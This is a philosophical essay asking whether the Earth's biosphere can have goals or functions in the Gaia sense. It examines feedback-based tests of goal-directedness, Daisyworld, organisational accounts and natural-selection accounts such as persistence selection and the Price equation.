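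When a homing torpedo drifts off course, the error changes its steering in a way that reduces the error. This is negative feedback, and Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by it. Their definition does not require the future to cause the present, because the signal that turns the torpedo arrives before it turns. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim by sight, so they classed the strike as purposeful but not teleological.

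Feedback does not guarantee success. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly and swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this failure to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes harder as a glass of water nears the mouth, until the water spills. The patient still has the goal of drinking, so a system can have a goal and be bad at reaching it. Global glaciations therefore do not by themselves prove that the Earth has no goal.

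### An added condition to exclude the marble

Two later writers tried to replace "may be interpreted" with a more exact test. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff looked for a match between a response and its circumstances. When a gun tracks an aircraft, the aircraft's earlier path determines both where the aircraft will be and where the gun points. If the aircraft had turned the other way, both would have changed, and the shell would still have hit. Sommerhoff counts a response as directed at an outcome if the match would hold across a range of such cases.

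The philosopher Ernest Nagel applied a similar idea to systems that hold something steady, in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and again in 1977. When a change in one variable would move the system away from the outcome, another variable changes to compensate. Nagel required the two variables to be independent, meaning that at any given moment either could have had a different value while the other stayed the same.

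A heated room meets this condition. To stay at 20 °C, it needs its heater to replace the heat that it loses:

$$h = k\,(20 - T_{\text{out}})$$

Here $h$ is the heater's output, $T_{\text{out}}$ is the outdoor temperature and $k$ measures how easily heat escapes from the room. The heater could physically be off on a freezing night or at full power on a mild one. $h$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ match only because there is a thermostat.

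For a marble of mass $m$ in a bowl, the force along the surface is

$$F = -mg\sin\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the slope at the point where the marble sits and $g$ is the strength of gravity. The slope fixes the force, so a marble cannot sit on the side of the bowl with no force on it, or with a force that pushes it outwards. Nothing has to match the compensation to the disturbance.

The test then has four steps:

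1. Choose an outcome and a range of disturbances in advance.
2. Disturb the system and see whether it returns to the outcome. This is recovery, which much of the literature calls persistence.
3. Start the system somewhere else, or block its usual route, and see whether it still reaches the outcome. This is plasticity.
4. Find the variable that compensates, and check that it could have had the wrong value for the disturbance.

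| System | Chosen outcome | Recovery | Plasticity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Rest at the bottom | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pendulum without friction | Rest at the lowest point | No | No | No |
| Pendulum with friction | Rest at the lowest point | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thermostat and heater | Room at 20 °C | Yes | Yes, but by only one means | Yes |
| Bacterium looking for food | Arrival in richer water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
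| Daisyworld | Black daisies at 27.5 °C, white daisies at 17.5 °C | Yes, until the sun is too bright | Yes, within limits | Yes |

Without friction, pushing a pendulum harder makes it swing more widely forever. It passes through its lowest point but never stays there. Friction brings it to rest at that point, and it then gives the same results as the marble.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, describe how a foraging bacterium swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It lengthens the runs that take it towards more food, so on average it moves up the food gradient. If a sand grain knocks it off course, it soon starts moving up the gradient again. The bacterium passes the independence check because one with a faulty sensor could lengthen the wrong runs.

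On Daisyworld, the sun's brightness is the disturbance and the mix of daisies compensates for it. The two are independent because when the sun brightens, the planet has too many black daisies until white ones spread.

The independence check is less objective than it looks. A marble's position and velocity can vary independently, because someone can flick it in any direction from any point in the bowl. An observer who named velocity as the compensating variable would have to conclude that the marble passes the check. Nagel could answer that the compensating variable is force, but the result of the check would then depend on a prior judgement about what counts as compensation.

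### Too many systems and too many goals

*Biological agency*, a 2025 critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* by James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, gives two examples of how easily a system can show recovery and plasticity. Multicellular organisms tend towards death from any starting point and despite most interruptions, yet nobody thinks death is their goal. Living things also tend to stay close to the ground. Nagel's condition rules out the ground as a goal for the same reason it rules out the bottom of the bowl. Whether the condition rules out death is less clear, because many separate processes lead to death and stopping one leaves the rest running.

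A lifeless planet is a more serious problem for applying the test to Gaia. If silicate weathering controls the planet's climate, carbon dioxide compensates for changes in the sun. The planet recovers from both warm and cold disturbances, and it could have had too little carbon dioxide for a faint sun. It therefore passes every step of the test through volcanoes, rain and rock alone. One could accept that such a planet has a goal, but then the Earth's passing would be no evidence that life helps it pass.

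The test also doesn't identify *which* outcome is the goal. DiFrisco and Gawne quote the philosopher Samir Okasha, who says that a process's goal is "heavily underdetermined" by what the process does. When Daisyworld's sun changes, for example, the planet restores the temperatures of both kinds of daisy and of the bare ground, the daisies' growth rate and the total area they cover, and any of these could be the goal.

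Testing more kinds of disturbance shortens the list of candidate goals. If the daisies' death rate rises, their temperatures do not change but they cover less ground, which rules out the area covered. If heat spreads more easily, so that the temperature gap between black and white daisies halves, the black daisies settle at 25 °C and the white at 20 °C, and both grow faster. This rules out their temperatures and growth rate. The only candidate left is the temperature of the bare ground, which stays at 22.5 °C. Daisies grow best at this temperature, but it occurs only where there are no daisies.

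### Goals that do not exist

The philosopher Richard Taylor raised a different kind of objection in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that the 1943 definition of behaviour as any change relative to the surroundings would make a motionless object "behave" whenever things moved around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, that he seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes an example from that reply, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if the car had mechanical senses and controls instead of a human driver.

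Taylor's more lasting objection was that people pursue things that do not exist. Someone hunting for the philosopher's stone receives no signals from it and will never stand in any spatial relation to it. Israel Scheffler raised the same difficulty in 1959 with the example of a cat waiting at an empty mousehole. The cat is plainly waiting for a mouse, even though there is no mouse guiding its behavior.

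A defender can answer that the cat would pounce if a mouse appeared. The test then depends on what a system would do rather than what it does, which is also the natural way to deal with goals that a system never reaches. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda describes a cheetah that would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left. The cheetah is trying to catch the gazelle even if it fails. This answer is harder to apply to someone seeking the philosopher's stone, because it is unclear what the seeker would do on meeting an impossible object.

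This objection mostly doesn't apply to regulation, because the outcome of regulation is a state of the system itself, such as a temperature. It does apply to the optimising version of the Gaia hypothesis. In *Gaia, teleologia e função*, Nunes Neto and El-Hani (2006) repeat Kirchner's argument that no single state of the planet could be best for all life, because different organisms need different conditions. Oxygen, for example, is essential to some and kills others. If there is no such state, nobody can test whether the Earth returns to it.

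### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

In Babcock and McShea's *field theory*, a goal-directed thing is one that a larger physical structure, or field, guides from outside. Food diffusing through a pond guides a bacterium, the sound of a ship guides a torpedo, and gravity guides a billiard ball that is over a pocket. Babcock and McShea do not try to separate living systems from purely physical ones. In their theory, recovery and plasticity go together because a field covers a wide area, so it can direct something from many starting points and redirect it after a knock. They regard both as signs of a goal, not as its definition.

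Guidance is rarely perfect. Collisions and currents push things off course, and a bacterium's own tumbles are random. Babcock and McShea call such deviations "freedom" and think having a goal requires some of it. A lion counts as *trying* to catch a gazelle partly because it could fail, and it usually does. It is therefore natural to ask how strongly a system is directed instead of whether it is. In *Operationalizing goal directedness* (2020), Lee and McShea proposed measuring recovery and plasticity for this reason.

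One could measure the share of disturbances from which a system recovers, how long recovery takes, and how many starting points lead to the same outcome. Daisyworld would score lower as its sun brightened, because it would take longer to recover from losing half its daisies and eventually would not recover at all.

A scale of recovery and plasticity would rank marbles above lions. The marble returns to the bottom from every point in the bowl, after any push too weak to throw it out, while the lion usually fails to catch its prey. Babcock and McShea can point out that the marble has much less freedom, but if that matters, recovery and plasticity are not enough to measure how goal-directed something is.

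Thinking in degrees suits the Earth's uneven record. Nunes Neto and El-Hani discuss a 1992 proposal by Connie Barlow and Tyler Volk to stop asking whether Gaia exists and to describe periods of the Earth's history as more or less "Gaian". A stable period would be more Gaian than an unstable one if life clearly contributed to the stability. The Great Oxidation would score low, below the period of relatively steady oxygen that followed.

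A field that could guide the whole biosphere is harder to find. Sunlight surrounds the planet, but it does not push the temperature back towards any particular value. The best candidate is the atmosphere, which is inside the system. Babcock and McShea describe thyroid hormones as a field within the body, because they circulate everywhere and direct the responses of the brain, heart and liver. The atmosphere similarly reaches organisms all over the planet and affects how they grow. But this makes the atmosphere a field that guides organisms, and does not show that anything guides the atmosphere itself.

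### Systems that depend on their own activity

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed another repair, the organisational account, in 2009. They start from the fact that some systems would cease to exist if they stopped acting. The simplest example is a candle flame, which goes out unless its heat keeps vaporising wax and drawing in air.

Living things are more complicated, because their parts maintain one another. The account calls this *closure of constraints*. A constraint channels a process while staying much the same itself, as an artery channels blood. Constraints are closed when each depends on others in the network and helps to maintain others. The heart, for example, pumps blood through the lungs, which supply the oxygen the heart needs to keep beating. On this account, a system has a goal when its activity maintains the conditions that activity depends on. Barandiaran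 and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, extend the approach to behaviour and offer it as an alternative to explaining biological norms through natural selection.

The account handles several of the earlier cases well. A marble does not need to be at the bottom of its bowl to exist, and a thermostat does not need a warm room. Fulda calls the thermostat's goal *derivative* because it comes from the design. A bacterium, by contrast, starves if it cannot find food. The account also rules out death as a goal, since dying does not maintain the system.

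Reproduction is a harder case for the feedback test. DiFrisco and Gawne describe *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials in which the males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and liver damage and die soon after the breeding season. Males kept away from females live longer. Mating is as clearly goal-directed as any behaviour, yet it destroys the animal. A supporter of the test could count the offspring as part of what the behaviour maintains, but this would not apply to a biosphere, which has no offspring.

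Fulda objects more generally that goals seem to explain nothing on this account. Describing closure entirely in terms of causes and effects gives goals a place in the physical world, but someone who already knows which parts maintain which others learns nothing more from being told that the system has a goal. He recommends first identifying agents by their behaviour, then using closure to explain how such behaviour is physically possible.

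Whether Daisyworld meets the organisational standard depends on how bright its sun is. At $L = 1$, even a lifeless planet would be at a temperature that suits daisies, so they do not need to regulate it. At $L = 1.3$, a lifeless planet would be too hot for daisies, so they survive only because of their combined effect on its temperature. Even then, the dependence is mostly one-way, because the black daisies need the white ones to cool the planet, but the white ones would do well without the black. In this respect Daisyworld is more like a candle flame than like a heart and lungs, which depend on each other.

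The Earth has better examples of mutual dependence. Plants and algae supply animals and many microbes with food and oxygen, and receive carbon dioxide and nutrients in return. The case is weaker for temperature, because weathering would do much to regulate it even without life. Nunes Neto and El-Hani do not apply the organisational account, but they describe the biosphere as less cohesive and less integrated in space and time than an organism, which is a reason to doubt that the account fits the biosphere as a whole. The biosphere therefore meets the standard only in part, and better for some chemical cycles than for the climate.

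### Whether goals need natural selection

DiFrisco and Gawne think that people who propose these repairs look for goals in the wrong place. They criticise what they call the biological agency perspective, the view that organisms have an inherent capacity to pursue goals and that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain this capacity. They recognise only two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the pursuit of goals that a mind represents. Saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing does not help anyone predict when healing will fail or decide which molecule to study.

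Selection history offers a good way to choose among possible goals. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets and panes of glass, so an experimenter who relied on feedback could easily conclude that they were looking for shiny horizontal surfaces. But such surfaces used to be water, and insects that laid their eggs in water left more descendants. This history shows that their goal is water and that laying eggs on a car bonnet is a mistake.

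In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the critique confuses a phenomenon with a rival explanation of it. He observes that photosynthesis is also a name for a collection of molecular processes, and biologists do not discard the name once they understand the molecules. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares in general, but not which way a hare will turn or when a fox will give up. Ball also points out that biologists already assume goals when they describe how cells correct errors in copying DNA, since a cell can make an error only if there was something it was supposed to do.

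Ball is right that explaining where a goal came from does not explain how a system pursues it. This justifies studying agency, but it does not support the stronger claim that DiFrisco and Gawne attack, which Ball does not defend. He agrees with them that organisms' goals come from evolution, writing that "evolution introduces goals". His reply therefore gives no support for attributing goals to a biosphere that did not evolve by selection. That support would have to come from people who, like Fulda, treat an organism's purposes as separate from its evolutionary history.

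### What feedback can show about Gaia

Nunes Neto and El-Hani argue that Lovelock rejected teleology because he wrongly equated it with conscious purpose. In their view, any system in homeostasis tends towards an end state, so Kirchner's teleological version of Gaia follows from the homeostatic one. This is correct if a goal is an outcome that a system restores. But Kirchner's teleological version also claims that life regulates the planet *for its own sake*, and recovery from a disturbance is not evidence of that.

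They also apply Ernst Mayr's stricter standard, under which a goal-directed process needs a program that contains the goal. They find no such program in the rocks, oceans and air, which follow physical and chemical laws, or in the biosphere, whose organisms would be running conflicting programs. To keep teleology, they propose giving functions to parts of the Earth system, using Robert Cummins's definition of a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. But they admit that Cummins did not regard this kind of analysis as teleological. It can describe what a gas contributes to the climate without showing that the climate has a goal.

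Their main example is dimethyl sulphide. Rivers constantly wash sulphur into the sea, so something must carry it back to land. Most scientists assumed it was hydrogen sulphide, but Lovelock thought seawater contained too much oxygen for enough of that gas to survive. He looked for dimethyl sulphide instead, and found that marine algae give it off. In 1987 he and three colleagues proposed that the gas was part of a thermostat. Warmth and sunlight would make algae release more of it, the extra gas would help clouds form, and the clouds would shade and cool the water until the algae released less.

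This loop meets the feedback test's independence condition, because the algae's output could be wrong for the temperature. It leads to recovery only if the algae release more of the gas when the sea is warm. The evidence Kirchner cites suggests that over long periods the loop may instead have made temperature changes larger. If so, it fails the test's second step, recovery.

The evidence for regulation by living things is strongest for the level of oxygen and the supply of nitrogen in the sea, so these are the best candidates for goals of the biosphere. Even there, "goal" means only an outcome that the system tends to restore. The feedbacks would work the same way whether they persisted because they benefited life or arose by luck, so no experiment on how the Earth responds to disturbances can establish that it regulates itself for life's benefit.

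## Natural selection as a test of having a goal

The history of the Earth's feedbacks might show whether they exist because they benefit life, which experiments on them cannot show. Many philosophers of biology decide what a thing is *for* by asking how it came to exist, and treat its present behaviour as evidence at most. For living things, the relevant history is natural selection. A biosphere would pass this test if it regulated the Earth because earlier regulation had helped it to survive or spread.

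### Functions as selected effects

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credited Wright's article with reorienting the debate and thought much of the later work had refined Wright's idea.

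The formula needed refining because it assigns purposes to things that have none. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose of chlorine gas but faints from the fumes before he can fix it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its purpose.

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) required a more specific history. Roughly, a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, and it exists partly because they had that effect. Philosophers call this the *selected-effects account*. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and pass on the genes for building hearts. The leak is not a copy of anything, so it has no function on this account.

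On this account, selection takes the place of an engineer's intention by setting a standard that a thing can fail to meet. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because ancestral hearts pumped. Millikan covers designed objects with a second clause, which lets a product take its function from whatever produced it. A thermostat gets its function from its engineers' intentions, which in her view have functions of their own.

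William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection, and several philosophers objected that "function" therefore cannot mean "selected effect". Millikan replied that she was not analysing the meaning of a word. People could identify functions before anyone knew about natural selection, just as they could talk about water before chemists found that it is H₂O. Karen Neander, who also defended the account, did offer it as an analysis of a concept, the one that modern biologists use.

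Millikan accepts the odd consequence that if scattered molecules happened to come together as an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump but would have no function, because it would have no history. She regards complicated feedback as a *sign* of purpose, much as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, and thinks that in the actual world the sign is always reliable. Her claim holds only if silicate weathering doesn't count as complicated, since it is a negative feedback that no selection process produced.

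Lovelock and Margulis suggested that the purpose of methane was to maintain the level of oxygen. Microbes make methane to get energy from the reaction, and oxygen poisons most of these microbes. On this account, maintaining oxygen is a by-product, however useful to animals, unless methane production spread *because* it had that effect.

### One purpose for each agent

A system may have no goal even if many of its parts have functions. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha argued that biologists may treat an evolved entity as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved to serve the same overall end, without serious conflict among them.

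Organisms mostly meet this condition. A bird's wings, eyes and fear of cats all help it survive and reproduce. Most of its genes reach the next generation by the same route, through its eggs or sperm, so what helps one usually helps the rest. But some mice carry a stretch of DNA that disables sperm that lack it. This DNA therefore gets into far more than half of a male's offspring, although it can harm the mice that inherit it. If most of a mouse's genes behaved like this, there would be no single answer to what the mouse was trying to do.

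Hermida and Okasha use a related standard for the biosphere. They would count it as an "adapted unit" only if it had traits that evolved because those traits benefited the biosphere as a whole.

### Lewontin's recipe and the two objections

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin stated what natural selection needs in order to work. Doolittle calls the list "Lewontin's Recipe":

- **Variation:** individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
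- **Differences in fitness:** some of these variants survive and reproduce better than others.
- **Heredity:** offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce.

The population-of-one objection is that the biosphere has none of the three properties. There is only one biosphere, so it has no others to differ from or outcompete, and it has no offspring to resemble it.

The other objection concerns selection among the organisms inside the biosphere. Suppose that making a certain gas costs a microbe a fraction $c$ of its growth, and that the gas improves the climate for everything on the planet. Let $W$ be the factor by which microbes multiply in each generation if they do not pay this cost. Producers multiply by $W(1-c)$ and free riders, which make no gas, by $W$. In each generation, the ratio of free riders to producers therefore rises by a factor of

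$$\frac{W}{W(1-c)} = \frac{1}{1-c}$$

$W$ cancels because both kinds live in the same climate. A better climate raises $W$ for everyone, so the benefit, however large, doesn't help the producers compete against the free riders. If $c$ is 5 per cent, free riders that start as one microbe in a thousand make up about 97 per cent of the population after 200 generations.

Gaia's defenders reply that organisms sacrifice nothing to regulate the planet. Lenton explains that they came to agree that regulation must depend mainly on by-products of metabolisms that evolved for other reasons. Oxygen is a waste product of photosynthesis, so a mutant would gain nothing by holding it back. This reply avoids the free-rider problem but gives up the claim that regulation is a function of these metabolisms. If producing an effect on the planet lowers an organism's fitness, free riders will spread; otherwise,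 the effect is probably a by-product of something else.

A gas that affects the climate can also benefit the organisms that produce it. Lenton mentions the possibility that dimethyl sulphide helps patches of cloned algae disperse a few of their members through the air. The gas's function would then be dispersal, and any cooling would still be a by-product.

### Doolittle's change of mind

Doolittle raised both objections in 1981. In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* (2019), he argued that he and Dawkins had been wrong to require either rival planets or reproduction.

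In 2014 he had dropped the requirement for reproduction, using a simple model of things that never reproduce and can only survive or disappear. Suppose there are 1,000 of them. Half have a 10 per cent chance of disappearing in each period, and the other half have a feature that cuts the risk to 5 per cent. After 50 periods about 41 are left, and all but two or three have the feature. Its share of the population has risen from 50 per cent to about 94 per cent through survival alone, a process called *persistence selection*.

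Hermida and Okasha accept that persistence selection is a real form of natural selection, although they quote Godfrey-Smith's description of selection without reproduction as "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". It is weaker because reproduction makes many copies of a successful variant, any of which may acquire the next improvement. Persistence selection only removes things, so, as Boyle notes, it may do no more than sort the variation that was there at the start. Doolittle answers that things that last longer have more time to acquire a second protective feature, and then a third.

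Persistence selection still needs a population, and Doolittle found one in the early history of life. All known organisms descend from the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA. LUCA was already a sophisticated cell, so other cells probably lived at the same time and founded lines of descent that later died out. An ancestor and all its descendants form a *clade*. A clade cannot reproduce, because its descendants are part of the same clade, but some clades outlast others.

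Doolittle thinks LUCA's clade survived partly because of properties that no single organism has. Its members share a biochemistry, which lets them eat one another, and a genetic code, which lets them use one another's genes. The clade also came to contain many species in many places. He illustrates selection at this level with a chemostat, a tank that keeps growing cells at a constant density. A mutation that makes a cell's descendants vary in their preferred temperature harms many of them while the temperature is steady, but if the temperature changes, the varied clone can outlast the uniform ones.

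He concluded from this in 2019 that global feedbacks could have the purpose of keeping the planet fit for life "in the same sense" that the circulatory system has the purpose of supplying tissues with oxygen. The argument works better for a good genetic code, which helps only the clade that has it, than for a mild climate, which would have helped LUCA's rivals on the same planet just as much. This free-rider problem, which also arises among microbes, means that a mild climate cannot explain why LUCA's clade outlasted its rivals.

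Hermida and Okasha also object that any rival clades disappeared very early, while most of the features that Gaia's supporters want to explain, such as an oxygen-rich atmosphere, arose much later. Branches of LUCA's clade still compete with one another, but that is not selection of the whole clade.

### The song and the singers

Ecosystems are a more obvious population, since the Earth has many of them and they come and go, but heredity is a problem. Doolittle quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that "if there are too many parents there are no parents at all." A pea plant gets its genes from at most two parents and resembles them more than it resembles other peas. A new pond may get each of its species from a different older pond, so it need not resemble any one of those ponds in particular.

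Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen avoided this problem by proposing that selection can act on a chemical cycle, whatever species carry it out. In the nitrogen cycle, some microbes take nitrogen from the air, others convert it into nitrate, and others return it to the air. Many unrelated species can perform each step, and genes for the steps pass between them. Doolittle and Inkpen called their theory "It's the song, not the singer" because a song can outlive all its singers if new people keep learning it.

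Although the cycle has no offspring, it affects which genes spread, because as long as it runs it provides a living for any organism that can perform one of its steps. Doolittle describes this using a distinction from the philosopher David Hull. *Replicators*, such as genes, pass on copies of themselves. *Interactors*, such as organisms, interact with the environment as units, and their success or failure determines which replicators spread. In Doolittle's theory, a cycle is an interactor, and interactors do not have to reproduce.

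Cycles are hard to count, however, because they share steps and feed into one another. It is often unclear whether two cycles compete, help sustain each other, or are parts of a single cycle, and without knowing this, nobody can say which cycles have outlasted others.

### A simulated contest between two cycles

*Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects* (Boyle, Moody and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling cycles apart by their lasting effects on the planet. It tests the idea in a model with four species, A to D, and one nutrient that occurs in three forms.

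Species A turns form 1 of the nutrient into form 2, and species B turns form 2 back into form 1, making a short loop. Species C and D make a longer loop with B. C turns form 1 into form 3, D turns form 3 into form 2, and B turns form 2 back into form 1. The two loops overlap because both need B. In each species, some individuals perform the reaction and others do not. Those that do reproduce slightly faster when the form they convert is plentiful.

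The short loop also affects the climate. By-products of A and B react together and use up a store of some substance, which Boyle and colleagues compare to a frozen reservoir of greenhouse gas. When the store runs out, a climate variable jumps. Above a certain value, it kills members of species C, which breaks the longer loop.

Boyle and colleagues first compared two runs that differed only in how slowly the climate variable changed relative to the species. When it changed 10 times more slowly, the store ran out, C declined and the short loop displaced the long one. When it changed 20 times more slowly, the system stayed at its initial equilibrium. They then varied other settings and averaged 1,000 runs for each combination. Nutrient recycling was greatest when selection for the performers was strong and the loops had no effect on the climate. When the climate effect was strong, the short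 loop generally displaced the long one.

The short loop won because of what it did to the climate. Selection within the species cannot explain why it won, because that selection favoured the performers equally in all four loops. But the short loop's success lowered the average amount of nutrient in the system, which Boyle and colleagues call a form of the tragedy of the commons.

They used a second model to estimate how likely such a contest is. For one to occur, a beneficial interaction between life and its surroundings must arise, survive selection among individual organisms, last long enough to affect the climate, and then gain an advantage from that effect. Their best guess is that the chance of all four happening is about 1 in 20. They therefore expect cycle selection to matter only in rare, major upheavals. One possible example they give is the Great Oxidation, when oxygen-based cycles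 displaced older ones.

The model shows that a cycle can outlast a rival because of its effect on the planet, but it is weak evidence that this happens often. Its designers decided that the climate variable would harm C and spare A, just as Watson and Lovelock decided which daisies would cool Daisyworld. The model also gives little support to the idea that selection among cycles makes a planet more habitable. When one cycle displaces another, the result preserves conditions that suit the winner, and Boyle concedes that this has no clear connection with habitability for life as a whole.

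### How a by-product can acquire a function

The short loop's effect on the climate began as a by-product of reactions that A and B performed for their own benefit. Hermida and Okasha argue that it need not remain one, and their argument is the best answer to critics of Gaia who would say that it must because it began as one.

They begin with an example that supports the critics. Suppose that grey squirrels forage better than red squirrels and drive them to extinction. Individual grey squirrels outcompeted individual red ones, and the fate of the two species was a side effect, so this is not selection between species.

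For their other example, suppose that selection in some species favours individuals that move away from their birthplace, perhaps because they avoid inbreeding. Those species come to occupy a wider geographic range. If species with wide ranges are also less likely to go extinct, wide ranges will become more common over millions of years. A wide range began as a by-product of selection on individuals, but it now has the function of protecting the species from extinction.

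In both examples, a trait of the species covaries positively with the species' survival, meaning that species with more of the trait tend to last longer. The examples differ in what explains this covariance. In the first, competition between individual squirrels explains it fully. In the second, the advantage of leaving home explains why some species have wide ranges, but not why those species last longer. Hermida and Okasha conclude that a trait has a function at a higher level if it covaries with success at that level for reasons that selection at the lower level does not explain.

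They think sexual reproduction in animals may be a real case. Species that reproduce without sex may lack the genetic variation they need to adapt to sudden changes, and so die out sooner. If so, sexual reproduction protects a species in a way that competition among its members does not explain.

The winning loop in the model by Boyle and colleagues also meets this standard. Its climate effect covaried with its success, and the covariance changed when the researchers altered only the climate settings. The effect's function for the loop would therefore be to suppress a species that its rival needs.

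Hermida and Okasha agree with Doolittle that selection can work without reproduction or direct competition, and that by-products can acquire functions. But they reject a Darwinian Gaia, because a covariance requires several things that differ, and there is only one biosphere.

### The Price equation

In 1970, the geneticist George Price devised an equation that makes this requirement exact. It divides any change in a trait's average value in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in the members themselves. *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia* (Bourrat, 2023) applies the equation to the biosphere.

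Let $Z_k$ be the value of some trait in member $k$ of a population, such as how much sunlight it reflects. Let $\Omega_k$ be that member's relative growth, which is its own growth divided by the population's average growth. Between two times, the average value of the trait, $\bar Z$, changes by

$$\Delta\bar Z = \mathrm{Cov}(\Omega_k, Z_k) + \mathrm{E}(\Omega_k\,\Delta Z_k)$$

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when members with more of the trait grow more. E is an average over all the members, and $\Delta Z_k$ is the change in the trait within member $k$, or between it and its offspring. Biologists call the second term *transmission bias*.

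Bourrat prefers a version that shows the connection with Lewontin's recipe:

$$\Delta\bar Z = H^2\,\beta_{\Omega Z}\,\mathrm{Var}(Z_k) + \mathrm{E}(\Delta Z_k)$$

$\mathrm{Var}(Z_k)$ is the variance of the trait, or how much the members differ in it. The slope $\beta_{\Omega Z}$ measures how strongly growth depends on the trait, and $H^2$ measures how closely offspring resemble their parents. These three terms correspond to Lewontin's conditions of variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. Because the equation multiplies them, selection has no effect if any of them is zero.

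For a population of one, the variance *is* zero, since a single value cannot differ from itself. The selection term vanishes, leaving

$$\Delta\bar Z = \Delta Z_k$$

This holds for any trait, however much it benefits the biosphere. The biosphere may change a great deal, but none of the change is due to selection among biospheres.

Bourrat's next step is to look inside the one member. If the biosphere consists of ecosystems, the same equation applies to them:

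$$\Delta Z_k = \mathrm{Cov}_k(\omega_{kj}, z_{kj}) + \mathrm{E}_k(\omega_{kj}\,\Delta z_{kj})$$

Here $z_{kj}$ and $\omega_{kj}$ are the trait and relative growth of ecosystem $j$ within biosphere $k$. Suppose there are four ecosystems of equal size. One is white and reflects all sunlight ($z = 1$), and three are black and reflect none ($z = 0$), so the planet's albedo is 0.25. The white ecosystem then doubles in size, one black ecosystem dies out, and the other two stay the same. Their relative growth is 2, 0, 1 and 1, which averages 1. The selection term is the average of $\omega z$ minus the product of the two averages:

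$$\frac{2\times1 + 0\times0 + 1\times0 + 1\times0}{4} - 1\times0.25 = 0.25$$

The planet's albedo rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The entire increase can be correctly described either as the result of selection among ecosystems or, in the equation for the whole planet, as transmission bias.

Bourrat concludes that Gaia is compatible with Darwinism, which is true in a limited sense. The equation is an identity, so it holds for every change, whether or not the change is good for life. If the planet were already too cold, the same selection would still make it whiter, which would be worse for life. Bourrat also points out that selection in one ecosystem can cancel out selection in another, with no net effect on the planet. He finds no flaw in the argument that adapted parts do not make an adapted whole, but he thinks it is also legitimate to call the Earth adapted if selection among its parts produced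 the trait in question.

### Selection among ecosystems

Selection among ecosystems can produce regulation only if it overcomes free riders. Dawkins considered this kind of selection in 1982 and doubted that anyone could make the idea work. Bourrat replies that harm often stays local. If organisms ruin their own patch, they die with it, and neighbours that did less damage move in. To wreck the whole system, a free rider would have to invade every habitat before the ones it exploited collapsed.

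Simulations that Lenton describes support this reply. In the Flask model, microbes live in several connected flasks, and their waste alters conditions in their own flask. Making the waste takes no extra resources. If all the microbes in a flask prefer the same conditions, selection within the flask cannot favour those that improve it, since they all share the result. But a community that improves its flask becomes denser, and dense communities spread into other flasks and displace sparse ones. When the modellers suddenly disturbed the environment, the microbes' average effect tended to oppose the disturbance.

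This also partly answers the worry about too many parents. Communities never moved between flasks intact, but they kept enough of their composition for selection to act on them. In another version, recycling a nutrient did put organisms at a disadvantage, but communities that recycled still spread because they were denser than communities of free riders.

Regulation in the flasks was best at intermediate rates of mixing, when communities could spread but conditions still differed from place to place. Soil, nutrients and temperature can differ locally, but carbon dioxide and oxygen mix throughout the atmosphere, so an ecosystem cannot keep the benefit of its effect on them to itself. Lenton explains the regulation of these gases by feedback on the growth of the whole community, without natural selection. For variables that affect the entire planet, Bourrat relies on sequential selection, in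 which one system passes through a series of states and remains longest in the stable ones.

### Which parts of the biosphere could have functions

If selection has to act among several things that differ, some effects of life are much better candidates for functions than others.

| Effect | Selection among | Possible function | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of oxygen by a photosynthesising microbe | Organisms | None, since oxygen is waste from capturing energy | Strong |
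| Wide geographic range | Species | Protecting the species from extinction | Plausible, but the example is hypothetical |
| Recycling of nutrients | Ecosystems or local cycles | Supporting a denser community, which spreads | Computer models |
| Climate effect of a global cycle | Rival cycles | Suppressing a rival | A computer model, and perhaps the Great Oxidation |
| Steady oxygen or temperature across the planet | Biospheres | None | No population exists |

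Recycling is the most promising of these candidates for a function above the level of the organism. Lenton suggests that life recycles some elements so intensely that selection at several levels may be needed to explain the recycling. Even then, the function would belong to the communities or cycles that competed.

Such functions do not give the biosphere a goal, because they do not serve a common end. A cycle may perform its function perfectly while poisoning the organisms its rival depends on. Doolittle replies that destructive species are no more a problem for his view than cancer is for the view that bodies have functions. But bodies have defences against cancer because animals with better defences left more offspring. No comparable history has given the biosphere defences against species that damage it, so it lacks the unity of purpose that Okasha requires.

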